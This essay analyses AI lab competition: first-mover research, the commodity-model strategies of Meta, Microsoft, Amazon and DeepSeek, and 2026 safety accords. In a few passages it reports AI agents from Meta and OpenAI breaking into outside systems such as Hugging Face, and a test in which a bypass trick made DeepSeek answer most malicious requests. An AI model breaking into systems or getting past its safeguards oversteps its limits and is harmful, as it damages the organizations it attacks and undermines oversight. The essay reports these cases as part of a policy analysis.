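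History supports the idea that a lead can last. The magazine *Advertising Age* compared the leading brands of 1923 with those of 1983 and found that 19 of 25 were still first, though the list favored stable markets. But many of these brands were not pioneers. Gillette, for example, entered the safety razor market 27 years after the first firm. An AI lab could likewise win a lasting prize without reaching AGI first, if it led when businesses began to use AGI widely.

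### Share, profit and method

Boulding and Christen (2003), in *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage*, confirmed that pioneers usually win more customers, but found that they are more profitable than later entrants only for about the first 12 to 14 years. After that, they earn less because their costs are higher. Pioneers could keep their profit advantage for longer if they had patents and a strong market position, and if customers learned little about the alternatives.

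Thirteen years of extra profit could still be a very good result for an investor in AI. In the earlier example, a profit of $250 billion a year that lasted forever was just large enough to justify spending $100 billion on two extra percentage points of probability. If the profit lasted only 13 years, those two points would be worth about $47 billion at the same 5 percent discount rate. But investors may demand a much higher return on a risky bet. At a 15 percent discount rate, the first 13 years make up 84 percent of the value of a permanent profit, so losing the lead after that would matter much less.

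How often researchers find a first-mover advantage depends heavily on their methods. *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods on Findings of First-Mover Advantage* (VanderWerf and Mahon, 1997) examined how four questionable practices affected the results of 90 tests from 22 studies: measuring market share instead of profit or survival, choosing particular industries to study, ignoring how strong each firm was to begin with, and leaving out firms that failed. According to Lieberman and Montgomery's summary, a test that used all four had a 99 percent chance of finding an advantage, while a test that used none had an 8 percent chance, about what random error alone would produce.

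VanderWerf and Mahon found little evidence that leaving out failed firms made a difference. This result and Golder and Tellis's can both be true, though they seem to conflict. Surveys that omit failed pioneers also omit failed followers. If both fail about equally often, the average market shares reported for both groups will be too high, but the comparison between them may still be roughly right. Ignoring a firm's initial strength was a bigger problem. A company with excellent engineers may enter first and succeed because of those engineers, in which case it would also have done well if it had entered a year later.

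Some careful research has found that pioneers do well. Lieberman and Montgomery's chapter describes research on money market funds, which competitors can easily copy. On average, the first fund of a given type had a 29 percent market share, the second 19 percent and the third 6 percent. After almost four decades, Lieberman concludes that being first is better in some circumstances but not in general.

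### The pace of technology and demand

In 2005, Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argued that a pioneer's chances depend on how quickly the technology improves and how quickly the market grows. Lieberman and Montgomery's chapter gives an example of each combination of the two rates.

| Technology | Market | Example | Prospects for a lasting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Scotch tape | Good, if something keeps competitors out |
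| Slow | Fast | Sewing machines | Good, if the pioneer can serve new groups of customers |
| Fast | Slow | Digital cameras | Poor, even in the short term |
| Fast | Fast | Personal computers | Poor, though quick profits are possible |

When technology improves quickly, the main danger to a pioneer is a better product rather than a copy. The danger is greatest when customers agree on what makes a product better, because then they all have reason to switch at once.

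A later study tested part of this theory on European mobile phone companies. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the pioneers of second-generation networks had larger market shares and higher profits, but lost both advantages when the third generation arrived.

Samsung is an important exception. Memory chips improve in generations, and once Samsung led the market, it entered each new generation before its competitors. Prices were high at the start of a generation because few other firms could make the chips yet, and Samsung used the profits to prepare for the next one. This is probably the best precedent for a lasting commercial lead in AI, which also advances in generations. But Samsung faced little competition at the start of each generation, which is rare for AI labs because a rival's model of similar quality tends to arrive within weeks or months.

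### Why firms hurried anyway

Golder and Tellis asked why companies would rush to be first if the rewards were so uncertain. They suggested that even a small chance of dominating a market might be worth the risk if the payoff was large enough. People who expect a decisive prize from AGI reason the same way.

People may also believe in first-mover advantage because the examples they notice are unrepresentative. *Believing in first mover advantage* (2007) describes experiments on where the belief comes from and whether corrections can reverse it. It argues that people's culture gives them examples in which moving first succeeds. Successful pioneers are easier to remember than failed ones, just as they are easier to survey.

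The internet boom of the 1990s shows what can happen when many firms share the belief. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, companies and their investors raced to be first without considering what would protect their lead. Tellis and Golder warned in an article for MarketingProfs that an obsession with being first too often led to "rushing to market with incomplete, inferior, and flawed products". This is the kind of racing that matters for AI safety, and it happened even though no one would call the prize decisive.

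Lieberman now thinks that giant companies should usually be fast followers and let someone else pay to create the market. He thinks a small startup has little choice but to be first, at least in a niche, because it cannot outspend a giant later. OpenAI and Anthropic began as small startups, so they had an ordinary commercial reason to hurry, apart from any belief about AGI.

### AI models, factor by factor

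Secrets have leaked faster in AI than in most of the industries Mansfield studied. He found that detailed information about a new product usually reached competitors within a year, whereas several labs had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's. Boulding and Christen found that patents were one of the conditions that helped pioneers stay profitable, but a patent on a training method would be hard to enforce against rivals that keep their methods secret.

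Chips and researchers are the obvious scarce resources, but labs can rent chips, even from one another, and Lieberman and Montgomery observed in 1998 that an advantage in staff is difficult to sustain when employees can leave. A leader may find it easier to keep its place in customers' memories. In a Norwegian study of discount grocery chains, the pioneers kept an advantage even though the stores were essentially alike. OpenAI may benefit from ChatGPT's fame in the same way, which would fit Altman's preference for a billion daily users over the best model. Fame should matter less to a business that tests several models before it buys one.

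Switching costs look low for the models themselves, since much of what a customer writes for one will work with another. They may be higher for the products around a model. A company that has connected an AI agent to its files and trained its staff to supervise it would need a good reason to start again. The example of money market funds suggests that the first seller of an easily copied product can still have an advantage, but a larger share of such a market is not necessarily more profitable.

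Network effects are probably weak in AI so far. A chatbot, unlike a telephone, is just as useful if nobody else has one. A 2004 study of 45 office products and consumer durables found that network effects shortened the average pioneer's survival, although they helped large pioneers and those with radically new or technologically advanced products. A leading AI lab would fit that description, so it could benefit if AI agents began to work mainly with others of the same brand.

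Followers can also buy newer equipment. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* analyzes "vintage effects", which let a later entrant use improved technology to make a better product at lower cost. A lab that builds its data centers two years after the leader can fill them with better chips. But if the leader has earned enough in the meantime, it can buy the same chips.

AI labs have been less rigid than many earlier pioneers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regularly release models that make their own previous ones obsolete. Golder and Tellis credit the same habit with keeping Gillette in the lead. As the labs grow, they may become more reluctant to replace their own models, particularly if they have signed long contracts for equipment that suits one way of building AI.

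The evidence on lead time may be the strongest argument against a lasting prize. Huff and Robinson (1994), in *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, compared 34 kinds of frequently purchased consumer goods and found that pioneers did better the longer they had before the next firm entered, but the second firm still erased the pioneer's market-share advantage after a little over two decades. Another study found that the average wait for a first competitor fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. A lab with a three-month lead has very little time to build customer habits before an alternative appears.

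A pioneer can also be too early. Firms that were first to make a new generation of chip-printing machines did badly if other suppliers had not yet solved problems with the materials the machines needed. The first firm to build AGI could face a similar delay while businesses reorganize their work to use it.

### What no earlier product could do

The research on pioneers is fairly good evidence about the commercial version of the belief. It provides little evidence about a lead that grows because AI improves itself, since none of the products studied could do its maker's research. It provides even less about whether a lead could put a company beyond the reach of a government, since products such as razors and photocopiers never threatened to do that.

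Learning curves are the closest thing to self-improvement in this literature. A firm that makes more of a product learns to make it more cheaply, which can bring in more customers. Lieberman found in 1989 that late entrants still got into 39 chemical industries with strong learning curves, because knowledge of the production process spread. Samsung's reinvested profits are evidence in the other direction. In both cases people did the research, and competitors could hire similar people.

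Someone who expects AI research to become fully automated could accept all these findings and still believe that the first lab to automate it will win everything. But their argument has to rest on automation, because being first has rarely been enough on its own.

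## How firms compete when they expect AI models to become commodities

Most of the pioneers in the last section eventually lost their lead to a follower. Some companies expect the same to happen with AI models and plan to make money from something other than having the best model.

### Why interchangeable models earn so little

Suppose two labs have each spent $1 billion training equally good models. Either model costs $2 per million tokens to run, and customers will buy 400 trillion tokens a year from whichever lab is cheaper. If both labs charge $7 per million, they split the market and each earns

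$5 × 200 million = $1 billion a year,

which covers its training costs within a year. If one lab cuts its price to $6.90, it wins every customer and earns $1.96 billion, while the other earns nothing. The second lab then undercuts the first, and both have reason to keep cutting until the price reaches $2. At that price neither recovers any of its $1 billion. The training cost doesn't stop the price from falling, because the labs have already spent the money.

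Real prices rarely fall that far. A lab that lacks the chips to serve every customer gains little by undercutting its rivals, so a shortage of computing power keeps prices higher. Models also differ more on hard tasks than on routine ones, where price already matters a great deal. Meta advertised its Muse Ember model mainly on cost in *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), reporting that it matched the best score of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost. In June 2026, Axios reported that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models.

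When model developers compete away their profits, their customers keep some of the savings, and companies that own something scarcer can collect the rest. Nvidia, for example, made a gross profit of about 75 cents on each dollar of sales in the year to January 2025. Cloud companies, phone makers and firms with valuable private data could also do well.

### Why a company would give a model away

Two products are complements if a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in 2002 that smart companies try to "commoditize their products' complements". Google did this with Android, which it gave to phone makers because cheap smartphones brought more people to its search engine.

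The same reasoning can justify a free AI model. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 for each hour of chip time it rents out. If customers rent 1 billion hours a year when they have to pay for a model and 3 billion when the model is free, a free model is worth $2 billion a year to the company.

Meta earns its money from advertising, so its reasons were a little different. In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told Dwarkesh Patel that Meta might spend $100 billion or more on AI over time, and that it would save billions if outside developers made its models run 10 percent more efficiently. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's AI as Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. In his July 2024 essay on open source, he added that releasing any one model would not give away much of an advantage because he expected competition to stay close, an argument that assumes no firm will take a decisive lead.

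When one company gives away a model, another may sell the complement. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) explains how to run the model at home on two Apple desktop computers, each with up to 512 gigabytes of memory. Anyone who does so gets the model free from Meta but buys the hardware from Apple.

### Google's "no moat" memo

According to Fortune (2023), a senior Google engineer named Luke Sernau circulated a memo inside the company in early April 2023. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Sernau thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, meaning lasting protection against competitors, and that open-source developers would overtake both.

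His evidence came mostly from the previous six weeks. Meta had released its LLaMA model to researchers in February, and someone leaked the weights about a week later. Volunteers then improved the model using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of changes to a model's weights. One such update cost about $100. A university team built a chatbot named Vicuna for $300. When people compared another chatbot, Koala, with ChatGPT, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time.

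Those comparisons overstated the small models' abilities. Several had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, and in May researchers at Berkeley found that such models picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. That summer, Demis Hassabis told The Verge that he thought the memo was genuine but disagreed with its conclusions.

Sernau was right that secrets would not last. He pointed out that researchers were regularly leaving Google and taking what they knew with them, and open models have since stayed within months of the best closed ones. But he was wrong that giant models were slowing Google down. The labs that kept training them stayed ahead, and the best open models also became much larger. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, while the models Sernau admired had about 13 billion.

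Sernau also predicted that people would not pay for a restricted model if a free one was comparable. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many customers did not find the free models comparable. Google followed part of his advice in February 2024 by publishing Gemma, a family of small open models, while keeping its best models closed. So far, the lack of a moat has helped other rich companies more than it has helped the hobbyists he had in mind.

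### Companies that use other firms' models

Amazon announced Bedrock, a service that lets its cloud customers choose among several developers' models, in April 2023. Amazon earns money from the computing whichever model a customer picks. In November 2023, days after OpenAI's board had fired and rehired Altman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, Adam Selipsky, told customers not to depend on a single model supplier. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024, but it still added OpenAI's open-weight models to Bedrock in August 2025.

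Microsoft depended much more on OpenAI, but it diversified too, in line with Nadella's view that corporate buyers want several suppliers. It offered DeepSeek's R1 to cloud customers within days of the model's release in January 2025 and added Anthropic's models to its Copilot office assistant that September. In November it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's computing power.

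Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in April 2025 that the company's strategy was to play "a very tight second". He thought it was cheaper to build models three to six months after someone else had done it first. Few, if any, large AI developers have publicly been more willing to let a rival lead. But at the time, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI on its own. Nine days after the two companies announced a new agreement that removed the restriction, Suleyman announced a superintelligence team. Microsoft's strategy may therefore have owed as much to the contract as to any belief that models would become commodities.

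Apple has spent far less than its peers. Its capital spending in fiscal 2025 was $12.7 billion, less than a fifth of Meta's that year. In January 2026 it announced that it would base its next AI models on Google's Gemini, for which Bloomberg had reported it would pay about $1 billion a year. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser, so access to Apple's users was apparently worth about 20 times as much as access to one of the world's best models. But Apple did not choose this position entirely freely, since it had tried to improve its assistant, Siri, with its own models and postponed the upgrade in March 2025.

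### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral released its first model for free in September 2023, five months after its founding, and quickly became well known. By February 2024 it was selling a better model, Mistral Large, without publishing the weights. It also helps companies run models on their own equipment, which fits Mensch's doubts about AGI. In September 2025 investors valued Mistral at €11.7 billion, a good result for a company that doesn't lead the field. But Mistral has no advertising or cloud business to pay for training if the price of models falls to cost.

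China has come closest to a price war. In May 2024, DeepSeek charged 1 yuan, or about 14 cents, for a million tokens of input to its V2 model. Within weeks, Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent, and Baidu made two of its models free. DeepSeek's R1, released the following January, cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for OpenAI's o1.

DeepSeek behaves like a commodity supplier, but its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is trying to build AGI. He said in a July 2024 interview that secrecy gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes quickly, and that a company's real protection is a team that keeps learning. A firm that thinks its staff matter more than its secrets can therefore publish its models and still hope to reach AGI first. Liang's hedge fund pays for DeepSeek, so the company has not needed high prices or outside investors who want them.

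### Meta before and after 2025

Meta comes closest to a before-and-after test, because it was the largest American company to give away its best models and then began building superintelligence privately. It released Llama 2 for research and commercial use in July 2023 (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*).

The Llama 2 license required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which kept the model from Meta's largest rivals. Meta released the larger Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025.

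Meta then changed its approach quickly. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In his July 30 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Meta's new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, with closed weights in April 2026, after a nine-month rebuild described in The Next Web's *Meta’s Muse Spark is here* (2026).

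| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $39.2 billion | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion (forecast) |
| Free cash flow | $52.1 billion | $43.6 billion | −$2.1 billion (third quarter only) |
| Main releases | Llama 3.1, open | Llama 4, open | Muse Spark, closed at first; Muse Wonder, closed |

The financial figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Meta (2026), and those for 2026 come from *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta's long-term debt also doubled in 2025, to $58.7 billion.

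The timing of Meta's spending doesn't fit very well with the idea that Zuckerberg started to believe in a decisive prize and then spent accordingly. In April 2025, two months before the Scale AI deal, Meta already planned to spend $64 billion to $72 billion that year, and it ended up at the top of that range. Its increase in 2026 was no larger than other companies'. Gerut cites an estimate that spending on technology infrastructure will rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026, so both Meta's spending and the industry's will nearly double. Alphabet, which did not change its strategy in 2025, also expected to double its spending.

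Meta had also stated its goal before, in January 2024, when Zuckerberg said the company wanted to build general intelligence and make it open source. In 2025 Meta mainly changed how it hired and what it published, and both changes have explanations other than a belief in a decisive prize. Llama 4 had disappointed users, and critics accused Meta of training it on test questions, which a former executive denied (Fortune, 2026). A company that has fallen behind may replace its team and stop publishing for a while, whatever it believes about the prize. A new American tax law also made data centers cheaper by letting companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner.

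Meta then partly returned to releasing open models. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reported that Meta promised new open models when it launched Muse Spark. In August 2026, Meta released a family of small open models and said it would open Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). It released that model's weights on October 15, three days after launching the more capable Muse Wonder. Meta now seems to release a model's weights once it has a better model to keep closed. Its spending rose throughout, while its openness fell and then recovered, so one change of belief is unlikely to explain both.

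### Spending heavily without expecting one winner

Zuckerberg doesn't expect a single winner, according to *亚历山大王首次自曝*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese account of an interview he gave in October 2026. In the same interview, published as Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026), he recalled agreeing to spend $100 billion to $200 billion before seeing the new models. Meta's finance chief had warned Wang that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", Witman (2026) reported in *A 44-minute call and a memo*.

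One reason to spend so much is independence. Wallace (2026), in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms*, connects the AI spending to a wish to own the whole product. Zuckerberg has spent heavily for that reason before. Reality Labs, Meta's headset and smart-glasses division, lost $19.2 billion in 2025, even though few people expect the first company to make good glasses to win a decisive prize.

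Another reason is that even a short lead can be valuable. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg wrote that rivals copy innovations within months, but that "maintaining even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable" because people want the most advanced model. He makes an exception for self-improvement, because he worries that a self-improving system could become so efficient that it commanded more effective computing power than everyone else combined. He proposes that several labs build enough data centers to keep up, so the fear of a decisive prize is part of his case for spending.

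Cloud companies have a simpler motive to invest, because they can sell computing whoever supplies the models. Amazon's spending forecast of about $200 billion for 2026 makes sense if customers want more computing. Alibaba, which gives away many of its Qwen models and rents out computing power, announced in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

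### How the two kinds of race differ

| | Expecting a decisive prize | Expecting commodity models |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hurry to be first, even at a loss | Stay close enough to satisfy customers |
| Secrecy | Guard methods and weights | Publish whatever helps to sell something else |
| Pricing | Accept losses to win users or fund research | Match rivals and cut running costs |
| Spending | Put computing power into research | Put it into serving customers |
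| Release | Possibly keep the best model for research | Release while the model can still earn money |
| A rival's lead | Catch up at almost any cost | Buy or copy the rival's model |

Most companies compete partly as if models will become commodities and partly as if the first firm to reach AGI will win a decisive prize. DeepSeek prices its models like a commodity supplier but aims for AGI. Anthropic expects AI self-improvement to matter enormously but still spends billions on marketing. Meta releases older models freely and competes on price, but it would not let a rival lead for long.

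Speed is the hardest difference to see from outside, because firms in a commodity market also lose money when they delay. Suppose a new model will earn an extra $100 million a day for the 60 days before rivals match it. A month of more safety testing would then cost $3 billion, half of those extra earnings. That is far less than the $100 billion that skipping tests was worth to a firm chasing a $5 trillion prize, but it is still a strong reason to hurry. Zuckerberg's essay opposes any policy that would delay American releases "even by a month".

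When a firm releases its models and what it keeps secret are better evidence of what it believes. A firm that expects a model's value to fade has little reason to keep a finished model to itself, whereas a firm that expects AI to improve itself might keep its best model private and use it to build the next one. Firms may also hold a model back for safety reasons, so a delayed release doesn't prove either belief.

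### Effects on safety

The less a firm gains by finishing first rather than second, the lower its enmity, which should make it more careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, safety is the lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.1 can be completely safe. But the copying that makes models interchangeable also shrinks leads. If the lead falls to 0.02 and enmity stays at 0.1, safety drops to 0.2, the same as in a winner-take-all race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1. A commodity race is clearly safer in this model only if enmity shrinks faster than the lead.

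Thin margins could also leave less money for safety. A company that hosts someone else's open model does not pay to train it or test its safety, so it can undercut the developer that did. This is a bigger problem for an independent lab such as Mistral than for Meta, which can fund safety work from its advertising revenue. But a company that has the money may not spend it well. Zuckerberg published his August essay days after a Meta model had hacked another company, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier, so neither company's approach prevented such accidents.

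Releasing a model's weights creates a risk that price competition alone does not, because anyone with the weights can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it, but others can undo that training, and Meta cannot recall the weights. Some open models had weak safeguards to begin with. In September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested.

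Openness has benefits too. Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face used open models while dealing with a security incident, and argues that wide access helps defenders fix weaknesses. The argument is stronger for software, which defenders can patch, than for biological weapons, which he admits call for more humility. Gan finds that labs would slow to a coordinated pace if they published every capability finding at once, so openness might also slow the race if labs shared their research as well as their weights. Meta is far from doing this, because it keeps its newest models closed.

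A race with more capable competitors is also harder to slow by agreement. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that Meta's arrival among the leaders ended hopes of a coordinated slowdown, because such an agreement fails if one company refuses, and Zuckerberg wants to go faster. Zuckerberg has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve the company's safety criteria and check each release against them. This power could stop Meta from releasing a dangerous model, but it does not slow development of the next one.

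## How much of the racing the belief explains

Even a firm that expects AI models to become commodities has reason to hurry, so speed alone does not show that a firm's leaders believe in a decisive prize. They may want this year's revenue or a successful share sale. They may also fear losing staff and chips to a rival, or China getting ahead of the United States.

These motives are hard to separate because any one of them can be enough. Suppose that launching a model a month early would earn a lab an extra $3 billion from customers. Its leaders think it would also improve their odds of a decisive prize by an amount worth $5 billion, but it would add $2 billion in expected damage from accidents. Either gain alone outweighs the damage, so the lab would still launch early if its leaders stopped believing in the prize, or if they still believed in it but the extra revenue disappeared. No percentage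 can describe how much of that decision the belief explains. It is more useful to look for conduct that only one motive predicts.

### Other reasons to hurry

A lab racing for revenue should work on what customers will soon pay for and serve them first when chips are short, while a lab that expects a decisive prize from self-improvement should put research ahead of products. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gave this low priority because it felt more urgency about self-improvement and automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. That choice fits the second pattern, but mathematics is a small market, so it probably cost OpenAI little revenue.

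Revenue can't explain the early years of the race, since OpenAI spent heavily long before it had a significant product. By 2026, Anthropic's sales were large enough that fear of losing customers could explain much of its haste. The belief therefore probably explains why these labs exist better than it explains when they release their models.

If a lab is hurrying to impress investors, we would expect it to time its launches to its fundraising and favor results that outsiders can see. In June, Bloomberg described Anthropic and OpenAI as trying to outdo each other in private funding rounds and then in going public. On September 29, OpenAI announced a slate of new products while it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. This timing is weak evidence, because a company that launches products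 constantly will always have launched something near a funding round. The belief in a decisive prize could also act through fundraising, since investors who hold it can speed up a lab whose managers don't.

Competition for staff and chips would lead labs to offer high pay and sign long contracts, even when their models are well ahead. It would also lead a lab with spare chips to rent them to whoever pays most. Someone who thought second place was worthless should refuse to supply a close competitor, but xAI has a deal to rent computing power to Anthropic. The deal is reportedly worth $15 billion a year, more than SpaceX and xAI together invested in AI in 2025. Musk may need the money to stay in the race, but the deal is some of the best evidence that his company does not treat every rival's progress as a disaster.

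Rivalry with China does not seem to be the main cause of the racing. If it were, American labs would have good reason to pool their research, and they should accept a common speed limit once China accepted one too. But they keep secrets from one another, and OpenAI's founders were worried about Google. The rivalry does more to explain why the American government has not slowed the labs down. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause", because the Chinese won't. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "then nothing else matters". Bessent is applying the belief in a decisive prize to countries, so national rivalry is not a fully separate cause.

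*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives overconfidence as another cause of excessive risk-taking, one likely to be common in a young industry full of startups. A founder who overrates the lab's precautions will take too much risk whether the reward is a decisive prize or a quarter's profits.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

During 2026, people at two of the leading labs said publicly that the race was dangerous, and both labs kept running.

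In *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The company expected to slow or pause its own development if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and each could verify that the others had stopped.

Those conditions would be hard to meet, because several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop on the same terms and agree in advance on what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thinks training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, a Cold War agreement to eliminate a class of missiles, as evidence that countries can verify such promises, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on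 the next generation of AI* calls the proposal an extremely complex form of arms control.

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), suggested that the lab with the best model could bring about a slowdown without a treaty if it stopped using the model for frontier research and gave everyone else access to it. Howard, who opposes slowing down, accused Anthropic of doing the opposite. Under his plan, a follower could still use the model to build a better one, and the frontier would advance anyway. But Anthropic could have taken this step alone and chose not to.

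Pachocki published his essay on September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He gave what he considers the strongest argument for continuing quickly, that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against other AI. He then wrote that the idea of racing forward "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped how serious the stakes are. He was warning against using the argument to excuse recklessness, not asking OpenAI to stop.

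He thought that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards, and he promised that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Yet he said OpenAI was directing its research toward self-improvement because he saw this as "the only way to remain at the frontier". He stressed that this did not make a great acceleration the right choice for researchers as a group. This is one of the clearest statements by a senior figure at a lab that what makes sense for one company may be wrong for all of them.

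Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, describing both as "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to State of AI, he told The Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. His account fits rivalry between two American labs over self-improvement better than fear of China or a push for sales. But he was a researcher, so he knew more about how the pressure felt inside the labs than about what their leaders expected to win.

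### Why a lab that wants a slower race may not slow alone

A lab can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still be unwilling to be the first to do so. The reason depends on whether the lab mainly hopes to win or mainly fears its rival's victory. The table gives made-up payoffs for each case.

| | Lab that hopes to win | Lab that fears its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| It races while its rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
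| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| It slows down while its rival races | 0 | 0 |

The hopeful lab does better by racing whatever its rival does, so it might sign an agreement to slow down and then look for ways to cheat. The fearful lab likes a joint slowdown best and would have no reason to break one. If p is the chance that its rival slows down, slowing down is worth 4p to the fearful lab, and racing is worth

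3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 2p.

The lab should therefore slow down only if p, the probability that its rival will slow down too, is greater than one half. A stronger fear of the rival winning makes it even harder to slow down first. If the lab rates the rival's victory at −4 instead of 0, p has to be greater than 83 percent.

Verification that rivals have also slowed down could be enough to make a lab slow down if it races because it fears a rival will win. A lab that races because it hopes to win would also need to face a penalty for racing. Anthropic asked for verification, as a fearful lab would. It worried that a slowdown might let the least cautious developers catch up, and wrote that a pause by one lab would merely "change who the front-runner is". However, as long as nobody can verify a pause, a hopeful lab could make the same offer without having to slow down.

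In Gan's model of three labs, if one slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. A likely reason is that when the prize is most of what a lab can gain, a rival whose odds of winning have just improved has more to lose in a disaster. A large prize makes the labs race harder, but it can also make them more likely to slow down when one lab does.

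OpenAI unilaterally paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, as Curi and colleagues report, though it still released Astra soon afterward. A lab that thought it could lose everything by delaying a few weeks would probably not have paused.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The first five companies compete to build the best models, while Nvidia sells them chips and profits when they speed up.

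The companies agreed to four layers of safety controls and audits:

- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the company should also make sure that its models do not break into other systems.
- A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
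- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. David Sacks presented the accord as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu.

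Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before because the accord doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI. An audit could delay a lab if it uncovered a serious problem, but a lab that passes can train its next model as quickly as it likes.

Competition law may be one reason speed was left out. Rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly can look like a cartel, and Gan notes that even the meetings about safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. The administration's wish to stay ahead of China would also have been reason enough to leave speed out.

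The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it with the heads of ten companies, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both documents. Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, while Google, Meta, xAI and the American and Chinese governments did not.

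The signers of the Paris Call promised mechanisms for shutting AI systems down, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. In the version Government.nl published as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signers acknowledge that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Neither agreement assures a lab that fears its rivals that they will slow down when it does.

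### Evidence that would separate the causes

Internal planning documents would be the best evidence, especially papers that executives wrote while deciding whether to delay a model. Executives who counted lost subscriptions were probably concerned mainly with revenue, while those who tried to value a month's lead in automated research gave the prize more weight. Musk's lawsuit produced documents of this kind from OpenAI's early years, but the public has seen few from 2026. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Without the executives' reasons, the report cannot show which pressure outweighed the warnings.

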